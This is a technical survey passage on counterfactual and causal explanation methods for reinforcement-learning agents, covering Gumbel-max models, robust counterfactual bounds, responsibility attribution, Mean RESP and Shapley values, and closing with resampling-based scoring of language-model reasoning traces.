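The fidelity test has the advantage of running in the agent's actual environment, so it can show that a supposedly important action has little effect there. Agreement with exact scores can't show this if both sets of scores use the same wrong transition function, such as the simplified wind in Drone Coverage.

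The two checks would coincide if the test replaced only one action with a different, random one, repeated this many times from the same state, and gave a reward of 1 when the predicate holds at the horizon. The average drop in reward would then be HXP's importance score. Connect4 would be a good place to try this, since researchers have already used it for both StateMask and HXP. They explained different agents, so the published results can't be compared, but someone could train a mask for the HXP agent and check how often the mask's top-ranked move matches the top move by exact HXP scores.

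## Counterfactuals that keep the chance events of the original history

HXP draws new chance events for every action it evaluates, so its score measures how risky an action was in general. Someone investigating a single accident may want to know what would have happened on that occasion, with the same chance events, such as gusts and slips. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) give the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have occurred without the breach in care.

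Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a car. Before acting, a driver can ask whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Afterward, the driver can ask whether braking hard prevented the accident. The second question is about an event that has already happened, and knowing how well braking usually works is generally not enough to answer it.

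### One slip, two scores

In the published lake history, the agent heads left toward a hole and misses it only because it slips sideways. If it slipped into the cell above, and no other hole adjoins the cell it slipped from, the one-step interventional score of moving left for the predicate "in a hole" is 0.467, as before.

The strict counterfactual keeps the slip that actually occurred. The agent tried to move left and ended up in the cell above, so it slipped to its right. With the same slip, moving up would have taken it to the cell on the right, moving right would have taken it to the cell below, and moving down would have taken it to the cell on the left, which is the hole. The actual move did not end in a fall, so its strict counterfactual score is 0 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = −0.333. Moving left was the most dangerous choice, but this time it turned out better than the average alternative.

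The two scores are consistent. If the agent had not slipped, moving left would have put it in the hole and every alternative would have been safe, for a score of 1. If it had slipped to its left, the score would again have been −0.333. The average of the three scores, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.333 − 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.467, which is the interventional score. Oberst and Sontag prove a general version of this result for expected rewards.

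A developer deciding whether to retrain the agent should use the interventional score, since the next slip may be different. The strict score is the right one for judging whether the move made a difference this time. A developer who judged the agent by the strict score alone would excuse a reckless move that happened to end well.

### What the transition function leaves open

To compute a strict counterfactual, a program needs a structural causal model, which separates chance from the agent's choice:

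next state = f(state, action, U)

U stands for all the chance events in that step, and its distribution doesn't depend on the action. Given U, the function f is deterministic. The program finds which values of U are compatible with the recorded transition, changes the action, and applies f again with those values. If several values of U are compatible, the result is a probability.

The calculation above assumed that the agent slips to one side of its heading, but gusts of wind could produce the same transition function. Suppose that with probability 0.2 a gust toward the upper right carries a horizontally moving agent into the cell above and a vertically moving one into the cell on the right. An opposite gust, also with probability 0.2, carries a horizontally moving agent into the cell below and a vertically moving one into the cell on the left. Each action then has the same possible results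 as before, with the same probabilities. The same is true if the gusts blow toward the upper left and lower right.

| Causal model | If the agent had moved up | If down | If right | Strict score of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips to one side of the heading | safe | hole | safe | −0.333 |
| Gusts to the upper right or lower left | safe | safe | safe | 0 |
| Gusts to the upper left or lower right | hole | hole | safe | −0.667 |
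| Gumbel-max | safe | hole with probability 0.06 | safe | −0.021 |

All four models give an interventional score of 0.467, and nobody could tell them apart by recording or simulating more crossings. Oberst and Sontag make the general point that nobody can test these assumptions with data. A programmer can read a simulator's code to see how it uses its random numbers, but a patient or a road has no such code to read.

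### The Gumbel-max model

The last row of the table uses the model that Oberst and Sontag introduced, which has since become a common choice. For every possible next state s′, the program draws a random number G(s′) from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The next state is the one with the highest total:

ln p(s′ | s, a) + G(s′)

This rule selects each state with exactly the probability that the transition function gives it. To compute a counterfactual, the program samples sets of Gumbel numbers that would have produced the recorded transition, then applies the rule to the same numbers using the other action's transition probabilities.

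On the lake, the agent ended up in the cell above even though the hole was three times as probable, so the hole's Gumbel number was probably low. If the agent had moved down, the probability of falling would therefore have been only 1/16, compared with the usual 0.2.

Oberst and Sontag justify the Gumbel-max model with a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose state x occurred, but state y was also possible. Under another action, the result can change to y only if the change of action multiplies the probability of y by a larger factor than that of x. In their example, an action leads to four states with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second state occurs. Another action would have had probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In one causal model that fits these numbers, the third state would have occurred instead. Stability rules this out because the other action makes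 the third state less likely and leaves the second state's probability unchanged. Under the Gumbel-max model, the result would have stayed the same with probability 0.77 and would have been the fourth state with probability 0.23.

The model in which the agent slips to one side of its heading violates this property, although the property sounds reasonable and the model is an ordinary way to program slippery ice. The Gumbel-max model assigns its random numbers to destination cells instead of headings. Once an alternative path leads to cells that the real agent could not have reached at the same step, the history contains no information about those cells' Gumbel numbers. From then on, the counterfactual probabilities are the ordinary transition probabilities.

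### The best sequence with a few changes

A strict counterfactual can also cover several actions at once. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* asks which alternative actions would have given the highest expected total reward if at most a fixed number of them could differ from the recorded ones. Its algorithm first uses the Gumbel-max model to estimate counterfactual transition probabilities P for each step of the history. It then works backward. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still available. If a is the recorded action at that step and R is the reward, h(s, r, c) is the larger of these two values:

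- keep a: R(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′, r − 1, c)
- use the best other action b: R(s, b) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, b) × h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

With no changes left, only the first option is available. The answer is a policy because some randomness usually remains even after the program takes the history into account, so the best second change may depend on how the first one turns out.

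The running time grows in proportion to the number of actions, steps and permitted changes, and to the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and up to ten changes, it takes about 800,000 basic operations to choose among more than 700 trillion possible action sequences. In the paper's synthetic test, which had the same numbers of states, actions and steps, estimating the counterfactual probabilities took an average of 62 seconds per history. Each estimate used 1,000 samples, so a typical sampling error is at most about 0.016. The policy is guaranteed to be the best only for these estimated probabilities.

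The same study applied the algorithm to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioral therapy for depression in 10 to 20 weekly sessions. Severity had five levels, and the actions were 11 discussion themes. Changing up to three sessions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only 20% of the patients. One patient's expected outcome improved by 9.5%, mainly because sessions on cognitive restructuring were replaced with behavioral activation as the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial considered this change sensible. Her opinion supports the advice in general but can't confirm what would have happened to that patient.

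Finding a better action in hindsight doesn't show that the original decision was poor. Suppose the goal is in the cell above the agent, and the agent is about to slip to the right of whichever direction it chooses. It can then reach the goal only by heading left, toward the hole. An algorithm that knows about the slip will recommend this move, but a sensible agent without that knowledge would never make it. The paper acknowledges that even an optimal policy can produce actions that look suboptimal in retrospect.

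### When states are continuous

A patient's blood pressure or a car's position can take any value in a range. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, handle such states with models in which the recorded transition determines the chance event exactly. In their experiments, each changing feature follows the form

next value = h(s, a) + φ(s, a) × u

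where neural networks supply the expected value h and the spread φ. Suppose a model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 with a spread of 1, and the patient's score turns out to be 10. Then u must be 2. If the prediction for a different dose is 7 with a spread of 0.5, the counterfactual score is 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 8. Every alternative sequence has a single certain result, and the program needs no sampling to find it.

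The search becomes harder because two sequences of actions almost never lead to exactly the same blood pressure, so the program can't merge them in a table. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding the best sequence with a limited number of changes is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The search uses a method called A*. The program keeps a list of partly built treatment sequences and always extends the one with the highest total, which is the reward so far plus an upper limit on the reward still to come. These limits rely on the assumption that similar states develop similarly under the same treatment and the same chance events, so a limit for one state gives a slightly looser limit for any nearby state. When a complete sequence reaches the top of the list, no other sequence can beat it, so it is the true optimum for the model. In the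 worst case, the program has to examine every sequence.

The test of A* search used hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps, with 25 possible combinations of drug and fluid doses at each step. With 12 steps and up to three changes, more than three million sequences are possible, but the search took about as much work as going through a full tree with 7,355 endpoints. Unlike the last-n approximation, A* saves this work without introducing error, because it discards only sequences that cannot be the best.

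The median patient's cumulative organ-failure score would have been 5% lower with the best three changes. For 176 patients, about 1%, it would have been at least 15% lower. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest that experts examine these cases more closely, which seems the right use for the results. The model had to be smooth enough for the limits to work, which made its fit to the data slightly worse.

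The choice of causal model still matters when states are continuous, because two models of this general kind can fit unlimited data equally well yet give different counterfactuals. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid this problem by giving each feature its own chance variable. They prove that models of this narrower type give the same counterfactuals whenever they give the same transition probabilities. Applying this result to patients requires the further assumption that a model of this type describes them.

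### Sharing responsibility between agents

Changing one action at a time can miss causes when either of two agents' actions would have been enough to produce the outcome. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have shattered the bottle anyway. If the score is computed by changing only one throw, neither throw appears to matter, just as no single button press mattered for the robot described earlier.

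Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, look for minimal sets of changes that would have altered the outcome. For each set, they divide the number of the agent's own actions that count as causes by the total number of changes. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these values. Saving the bottle takes two changes, one of them to Suzy's action, so her degree is 1/2.

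The number of possible sets of changes grows quickly, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores branches that have looked promising so far. Each branch adds one change to the set. Once the program finds a set that alters the outcome, it ignores every larger set that contains it. The user limits the total number of simulated steps.

They tested the method on three team card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. For each version of a game, they took 50 games that the team had lost, ran each method ten times per game, and allowed at most four changes in a set. With hands of up to nine or ten cards, depending on the game, they could also compute the exact degrees. These tests gave the program full knowledge of the chance events:

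| Game, 10 cards per player | Steps until every run had the exact degrees | Steps for an exhaustive search of one game |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | at most 420,000 | up to more than 10 billion |
| Spades | at most 350,000 | up to more than 6.2 billion |

The approximate method thus reached the exact answer with about 20,000 times fewer steps. Part of this gap arises because the exhaustive search also proves its answer right by checking every remaining set, while the tree search cannot confirm that it has found the right degrees. A brute-force search through the same tree is a fairer comparison. The new method needed almost five times fewer steps than that search in one test and at least 30% fewer in several others, but it was slower at the start in one version of Spades.

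The results were worse when the program had to infer the chance events from the record of the game. Triantafyllou and Radanovic drew ten possible sets of chance events per game from the Gumbel-max model and averaged the degrees. The largest error for either agent was at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computation would not have removed it, because the record contained too little information about the chance events. In many games, the degrees were wrong even when the program had enough steps to solve most of the sampled cases exactly. All their tests used the Gumbel-max model, so the errors don't include the effect of choosing the wrong causal model.

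### Limits that hold for many causal models

A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers from all the causal models that fit the transition function. Computing this range directly is slow because each possible chance event must specify a next state for every combination of state and action. A lake with only 16 cells and four actions has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible chance events. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) proves that short formulas give the same range.

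Let q be the probability of the recorded transition and p the usual probability that another action leads to the result in question. The record narrows the chance events down to a group with total probability q. The events that would produce the result after the other action have total probability p. These two groups overlap by at most the smaller of p and q, and by at least p + q − 1 if that is positive. Dividing by q gives the limits:

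max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, p/q)

For the agent that slipped past the hole, q is 0.2, and p is also 0.2 for moving up or down. The limits are 0 and 1, so the transition function alone doesn't determine whether either move would have ended in a fall. The strict score of moving left can be anywhere from −0.667 to 0, and the two gust models produce the two extremes. If the agent had gone straight, q would have been 0.6 and the limits for moving up or down would have been 0 and 0.33. The range is therefore often widest after an unlikely event, when people are most likely to ask what would otherwise have happened.

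Lally and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that, under the other action, the recorded result is at least as likely as usual, and any result that could have occurred but didn't is no more likely than usual. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one of their examples, it raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.65 for a state that could have occurred but didn't.

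On the lake, the two assumptions together narrow the score to between −0.067 and 0. That range excludes the score of −0.333 from the model in which the agent slips to one side of its heading. In that model, the agent is certain to fall after moving down, whereas monotonicity limits the probability of a fall to at most 0.2. Lally and colleagues also provide formulas that use neither assumption, and a user would need those for this ice.

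They tested the method in five environments. The table gives the average distance between the limits for a single transition and the average time to compute all the counterfactual probabilities for one history.

| Environment | Width, both assumptions | Width, no assumptions | Time for the limits | Time for Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, reliable moves | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 s | 56 s |
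| GridWorld, unreliable moves | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.34 s | 55 s |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 688 s | 2,940 s |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | 7.0 s | 74 s |

The limits are more cautious than the Gumbel-max probabilities. They are also 4 to 251 times faster to compute, because the formulas need no sampling.

Lally and colleagues take the small differences between the two width columns as evidence that their assumptions aren't too restrictive. But the averages leave out transitions with an upper limit of 0. In the lake example, the probability of a fall after moving up can be anywhere from 0 to 1 without the assumptions but is exactly 0 with them, so the average would leave out such a transition. The table may therefore understate how much the assumptions exclude.

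A program can use these ranges to search for the alternative policy with the highest worst-case reward. Over 100 histories on the lake, the worst-case reward of this policy averaged 37.3, compared with 2.6 for the policy based on the Gumbel-max model. This policy was bound to do at least as well because it maximizes worst-case reward, but the size of the gap shows how much reward an agent can lose by following advice based on a single causal model if that model is wrong.

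### Adding uncertainty about the probabilities

All of these limits require known transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead estimates the probabilities from recorded histories, with a confidence interval for each. The limits then cover every transition function within the intervals and, for each function, every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions.

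In GridWorld with reliable moves, they estimated the reward that a better policy would have earned. Its true average is 333. The table shows the average limits over 100 histories:

| Transition probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 histories | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| Estimated from 100,000 histories | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 histories | 241 | 389 | 148 |
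| Known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data reduces the width at first, but it would still be 138 even if the probabilities were known exactly. With a million histories, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the causal model, and more data of the same kind can't reduce it.

The same paper looks for the smallest number of changes that would have guaranteed a given expected reward under every model within the limits. In one GridWorld history, the agent ended up in a fire. With one change, a move back toward the start, most of the alternative paths avoid the fire but none reach the goal. With two changes allowed, the program corrects the move that led into the fire, and more than 60% of the paths reach the goal. Users can also ask how many changes would have turned a success into a failure. For the robot that pressed its button five times, the answer would be five, which is more informative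 than five scores of 0.

The Gumbel-max model often gave too few changes, particularly in GridWorld with reliable moves and in Aircraft. A user relying on it might believe that one different action would have prevented a failure when, under another causal model that fits the data equally well, that action would not have been enough.

One of the new formulas gives a lower limit that is safe but sometimes lower than necessary. Finding the tightest limit requires a separate optimization, which Lally and colleagues compared with the formula. The optimization narrowed the range for at most 4.4% of all transitions, by an average of at most 0.06. It had little effect on the recommended changes, so they prefer the quicker formula. In Aircraft, using the formula took 10 seconds per history, compared with 293 for the Gumbel-max version.

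## Exact and approximate causes of an agent's choice

The methods described so far mostly measure what an agent's action led to. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) instead explain why the agent chose the action, by identifying which features of its state, which rewards or which transition probabilities were responsible. Their method doesn't measure how much the choice mattered, and they stress that it can't explain why an action with uncertain results turned out as it did. But their paper compares exact and approximate explanations more thoroughly than most studies of sequential decisions do.

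In one example from Nashed and colleagues, a robot goes left at a junction on a small grid with four goals. If the user asks about the state, the causes are the robot's location and the fact that it isn't at a repair station. If the user asks about rewards, the causes are the rewards for two of the goals. When Nashed and colleagues changed the reward for repairs from −1 to 2, only one of those two goals still mattered, because the robot now preferred to keep collecting repair rewards. A user could see from this explanation that the objective was badly chosen, but might not have seen it from a score for the move to the left.

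### Testing for a cause

Nashed and colleagues represent the computation behind a decision as a causal graph with its variables arranged in layers. Arrows run only from one layer to the next, ending at the action. For questions about the state, the three layers are the features, the state they make up, and the action the policy takes there. For questions about rewards or transition probabilities, the graph follows the planning calculation, in which the rewards and probabilities of distant states affect the values of nearer states, and those values determine the action.

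Suppose a delivery robot takes a covered route if its parcel is fragile and it is either raining or windy, and today all three are true. With a sturdy parcel, it would have taken the open route, so the fragile parcel is a cause. Stopping the rain alone would change nothing, because it would still be windy. The test therefore allows some other variables, the witness set, to change as well. A set of variables X is a cause of the choice if some witness set and some new values meet two conditions:

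- If X keeps its original values, the agent makes the same choice after a change to any part of the witness set.
- If both X and the whole witness set change, the agent makes a different choice.

Rain passes the test with wind as the witness set. In calm weather, the robot still takes the covered route if it is raining, but not if it is dry. The parcel can't serve as the witness, because a sturdy parcel would change the route even in the rain. A cause is an actual cause if no smaller part of it is also a cause. This rules out the pair "fragile parcel and rain", since each is a cause by itself.

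The responsibility of a cause is 1/(1 + the number of variables in the witness set), so it is 1 for the fragile parcel and 1/2 each for rain and wind. The same test can detect redundant actions. For the robot that pressed a button five times when one press was enough, each press would have a responsibility of 1/5, whereas HXP gives each press a score of 0.

### From a test to a score

Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, Mean RESP, averages responsibility over many possible changes instead of using one witness set. For each candidate cause, it starts with an empty witness set and tries larger ones, giving the witness variables every combination of values. It divides the share of cases in which both conditions hold by one plus the size of the witness set.

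For rain, an empty witness set gives 0. With one witness variable, there are four cases:

| Witness variable | Value | Covered route if it rains? | Covered route if it is dry? | Counts toward rain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | windy | yes | yes | no |
| Wind | calm | yes | no | yes |
| Parcel | fragile | yes | yes | no |
| Parcel | sturdy | no | no | no |

One case in four counts, so the score for rain is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. The fragile parcel scores 1 with an empty witness set.

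These numbers depend on conventions that Nashed and colleagues leave open. A program may also divide by the number of values the candidate can take, which would halve both scores. It may stop at the smallest witness set that gives a positive score, as above, or average over all sizes, which would give about 0.58 for the parcel and 0.07 for rain. The published pseudocode stops early, although the text describes it as covering every size. In this example the parcel scores higher than rain under all of these conventions, but approximate and exact scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

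### Which shortcuts stay exact

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of features. In Lunar Lander, a test environment in which an agent lands a spacecraft, the state has eight features. Suppose each can take 20 values. For a single candidate, each of the other seven features is either left out of the witness set or given one of 20 values, so there are up to 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, ways to choose the set and its values.

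Some ways of reducing computation don't affect the answer. A program can remove every variable with no path to the action, and a decision problem that ends after a fixed number of steps can always be turned into an exact layered graph. If the problem has no fixed end, the program has to choose a horizon, drop the states beyond it, and delete arrows that would break the layers, which makes the result approximate.

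Rewards and probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a program must round them to a limited set, and its answer is exact only for the rounded problem. For the eight features of Lunar Lander, using two values instead of 20 would reduce the number of cases from 1.8 billion to 2,187, but might also remove the value at which the agent would have chosen a different action.

Applying one rule to every cell can reduce the computation much more. On a frozen lake with 100 cells and four actions, a program that considered ten possible sets of probabilities for each cell and action would have to check 10⁴⁰⁰ transition functions. If the same slip probability applies everywhere, the program can check just ten, one for each value of that probability. Nashed and colleagues point out that such a calculation can often still be exact, apart from rounding, because it covers every environment that the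 rule allows.

The program can also limit the size of the witness set. With a limit of one, it would find all three causes of the robot's route but none of the five button presses, each of which needs a witness set of four. The limit excludes the causes with low responsibility, which is reasonable if the user will see only the top few. It is a poor choice if the user wants to know whether the agent had several sufficient reasons for its choice.

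The least exact shortcut is beam search, which looks for the future states that most influenced the choice. At each step, it keeps only the m most influential states and continues from those. If all values have the same sign, the influence of a possible next state s′ is:

influence = |p(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′)| / |V(s)|

Here V is the expected future reward. Because the formula includes both probability and value, an unlikely but valuable outcome can be kept, whereas last-n would drop it. In the example of the robot at the junction, beam search identifies a goal reached through the less likely result of moving left. The method doesn't apply the formal test for a cause, so more computation would not make its answer exact.

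### How many samples are enough

Mean RESP can also test randomly chosen witness sets and values instead of all of them. Nashed and colleagues prove that this version never labels a non-cause as a cause, because a score above 0 requires finding a case that meets both conditions. It can still miss a cause, with a probability of at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ after n samples, where ρ is the cause's true score. For rain, with a score of 0.125, 35 samples bring this probability below 1%. A cause with a score of 0.001 could need about 4,600 samples.

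Estimating the score itself takes more samples. Nashed and colleagues derive an error bound that requires more samples as the number of other variables grows. With seven other features and a true score of 0.3, the bound requires about 9,300 samples for the estimate to be within 0.05 of the true score with 95% confidence. This seems unnecessarily cautious. If the estimate is a plain average of contributions between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 738 samples, as it did for rollouts, regardless of the number of features.

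In the Lunar Lander tests, Nashed and colleagues compared sampled scores with exact ones for single-feature causes only. They counted sampling as finished once the total error over all features fell below 0.01 and stayed there. The time needed to compute exact scores grew exponentially with the number of features, while sampling remained fast. Single-feature causes are the easiest case for the exact method, so sampling would probably save even more time on larger sets of features, but its accuracy would be less certain because there are many more candidates to test.

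Sampling tends to identify the most important causes first. In a separate test, Nashed and colleagues explained a classifier that used 16 votes by members of the US Congress. After ten samples, their ranking had the two most important votes in the right order but included only three of the correct top five. It included four after 50 samples and had all five in order after 95. A user who wanted only the main reason could have stopped much earlier than one who wanted a full list.

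### Why one measure of agreement is not enough

Nashed and colleagues propose eight measures for comparing the top few causes in an approximate explanation with those in an exact one. Two depend only on which causes are listed: one checks whether the lists are identical, and the other measures how many variables differ. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations compare the order of the causes. The other four compare the causes' scores, using the Euclidean distance between them, their Pearson correlation, the slope of the line that best fits one set to the other, and the share of the total score that goes to the top causes.

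They applied these measures to 60 Lunar Lander states, comparing the exact top four causes with the sampled ones after each of 5,000 samples. The two measures of order gave nearly the same information. But Euclidean distance quickly approached 0 while Spearman's correlation was still well below 1, probably because many causes had similar scores, so small errors could change their order.

For example, if the exact scores are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 and the approximate ones are 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, the distance is only 0.03 but the order is reversed. HXP's similarity score has the same weakness, as the lost game of Connect4 showed. However, a change of order among nearly equal scores hardly matters.

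The Pearson correlation and the share of score in the top causes improved at about the same rate but often responded to different errors. Nashed and colleagues therefore suggest using several measures together, for example to decide when to stop sampling. They don't claim to know which combination is best, because nobody has tested which differences between exact and approximate explanations matter to readers. Until someone does, a study can at least report one measure of order and one of size.

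### Disagreement with Shapley values

Even when an approximation closely matches its exact version, another reasonable definition of importance can give a different answer. Nashed and colleagues compared two definitions of a cause with Shapley values, the average feature contributions described earlier, on 60 states from each of four environments: Lunar Lander, a taxi, blackjack and highway driving. On average, the lists of top features differed by about 10% to 20%. The two definitions of a cause sometimes agreed less with each other than with Shapley values.

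Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, since Nashed and colleagues found that the scores changed little after roughly 2,000 samples but used the results after 1,000. Still, the comparison suggests a practical limit to how much exactness helps, because reducing the sampling error to almost nothing doesn't settle which feature was most important if the definitions give different answers.

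On average, responsibility resembles a Shapley value that gives less weight to changes involving many other variables. Nashed and colleagues state that a variable's Shapley value is never smaller than its responsibility, but their proof assumes that the variable never works against the agent's choice. Suppose an agent turns left when exactly one of two switches is on, and only the first is on now. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the first switch has a Shapley value of 0.25. Its Mean RESP score is at least 0.31, because the Shapley value subtracts the cases in which having the first switch on would prevent the left turn, while responsibility leaves them out.

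### Approximating Shapley values for agents

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes Shapley-value explanations of an agent's behavior, of its outcomes, and of predictions about those outcomes. Users can easily mistake one for another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that Shapley values computed from an agent's policy explain its decisions but not its performance, and that those computed from its value estimates explain neither.

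To explain outcomes, Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL measures how the expected reward would change if the agent couldn't observe certain features in one state but followed its normal policy everywhere else. HXP similarly changes one decision and then lets the policy continue, but it scores actions instead of features.

The cost of an exact explanation grows with the number of feature subsets multiplied by the number of states. Beechey and Şimşek used versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind to find out where this becomes too much:

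| Version of Mastermind | Features | States | States × feature subsets | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 | 8 | 53 | about 13,600 | all three kinds |
| 333 | 15 | over 100,000 | over 3 billion | behavior and predictions only |
| 463 | 36 | at least 280 billion | about 2 × 10²² | none |

In the smallest version, the mean squared error of the approximate values fell below 0.01. Beechey and Şimşek call this low, but it could still mean a typical error of nearly 0.1. When eight features share the credit for an action's probability, their scores add up to at most 1, so an error of 0.1 would be almost as large as the average score. The actual errors may be much smaller, but they would be easier to judge if compared with the error from setting every score to zero.

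One of their experiments shows why. They trained an agent and its explanation network together, and the error was low at the start, before either had learned anything. The untrained agent ignored its features, so the true Shapley values were close to 0, as were the untrained network's predictions. As the agent improved, the error rose sharply unless the explanation network received many more updates than the agent. With 10 or 50 updates for each of the agent's, the error stayed fairly low.

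FastSVERL has another source of error because it uses two networks in succession. The first estimates what the agent would do if it observed only some of the features, and the second learns Shapley values from those estimates, so errors in the estimates carry over into the explanation. Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn state that matches the observed features. In the smallest game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values instead of the first network's estimates.

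For the largest game, they could show only that training stabilized, after about a million updates for one network and 700,000 for the other. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the scores are accurate, because the second network may have learned to reproduce the first one's mistakes. In one example, unused parts of the game board correctly received almost no credit. This check is useful, but much weaker than a comparison with exact scores.

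### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues also ran two user studies of simulated highway driving. In one, 189 people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal method and three from simpler methods without a formal test for causes. For each kind of information that both approaches could use (state features, rewards or transitions), participants preferred the causal version.

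For one lane change, the simpler method explained only that the car was in the left lane. The causal method added that the car would have hit something in that lane within two seconds and that the right lane was empty. Participants also preferred explanations based on state features to those based on rewards or transitions. They ranked the simpler method's explanation from state features at least as high as the causal explanation from rewards.

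In the other study, Nashed and colleagues told 199 people that they were either passengers or drivers who could take control, then had them rate explanations. Only explanations about future states produced a clear difference between the two groups. Among drivers, explanations based on state features led to the fewest requests to take over, and those based on rewards to the most. Ratings of trust and understanding were strongly correlated (0.68).

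These results are useful for deciding how to present an explanation, but neither study compared exact explanations with approximate ones. Participants also did not have to predict what the car would do next, so, as in ACTER's user study, a higher rating may not reflect better understanding.

### An approximate search with an exact check

Approximation does less harm when a program can check the answer before the user sees it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to explain why a simulated car crashed. The candidate causes are obstacles on the track, not the car's actions or the features it observes.

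An agent's crash can have two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation, which is needed to reproduce the crash, is a minimal set of obstacles that would cause the same crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal would prevent the crash, so it is the kind needed to fix the failure. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore would not prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 would.

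To find a necessary explanation, the program first tries random sets of removals, 50 in the main test, and records which ones prevent the crash. Each obstacle's estimated responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest successful set that contains it. The program then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and looks among the removed obstacles for a smaller set that also prevents it. It confirms each step by running the simulator, so poor estimates of responsibility slow the search but don't make the answer wrong. The answer may still contain more obstacles than the smallest possible explanation.

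Yaacov and colleagues compared the guided search with an exhaustive search that tries small sets first, using 15 tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search needed fewer simulation runs in every setting, with reductions ranging from about 5% to 78%. In one of the hardest settings, it still needed an average of 2,305 runs, compared with 3,169 for the exhaustive search.

They also tested whether the explanations help to find a similar scene without the crash. Their program spent a third of its simulation runs on finding necessary explanations and the rest on moving only the obstacles in them. They compared it with random changes to the whole scene and with DeCaF, a method that learns from earlier simulations which scenes lead to failure. In the simpler of their two simulators, both their method and random search always succeeded. The table shows results from the more realistic one, MetaDrive,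 for 80 crashes per track with 16 to 19 obstacles:

| Track | Simulation runs allowed | Necessary explanations | Random search | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 100 | 72 | 63 | 50 |
| Curved | 200 | 72 | 68 | 58 |
| Curved | 300 | 75 | 72 | 59 |
| Straight | 100 | 59 | 30 | 20 |
| Straight | 200 | 65 | 35 | 29 |

On the curved track, random search does almost as well when it has more runs, and a difference of three crashes in 80 could easily be chance. On the straight track, the advantage over random search is large with either number of runs. With 400 runs, the necessary explanations also led to smaller changes to the original scene in almost every setting, including those where random search always succeeded.

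The check depends on a precise definition of success. Yaacov and colleagues count a crash into a different obstacle as a different outcome, so removing the obstacles in a necessary explanation may only replace one crash with another. They also assume that the same scene always produces the same result. On a slippery lake, one successful run wouldn't show that a change had prevented the fall, so the program would have to estimate probabilities again.

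## Resampling the steps of language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. To score one step of a trace, a researcher can treat the text so far as the state, the next sentence as the action and the final answer as the outcome. The action can also be a call to a tool such as a search engine.

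Computing exact scores is infeasible here. Even if a model had only two ways to continue after each sentence, a trace of 144 sentences would have about 2 × 10⁴³ versions. Merging scenarios doesn't help, because the state is the whole text, so two different traces never reach the same state. Researchers instead use rollouts, which only require running the model from any point in the text.

### How resampling scores a sentence

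Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score each sentence in four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first group, keep only the rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. A second model turns both sentences into lists of numbers, and the pair counts as different if their similarity is below the median of 0.8.
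4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

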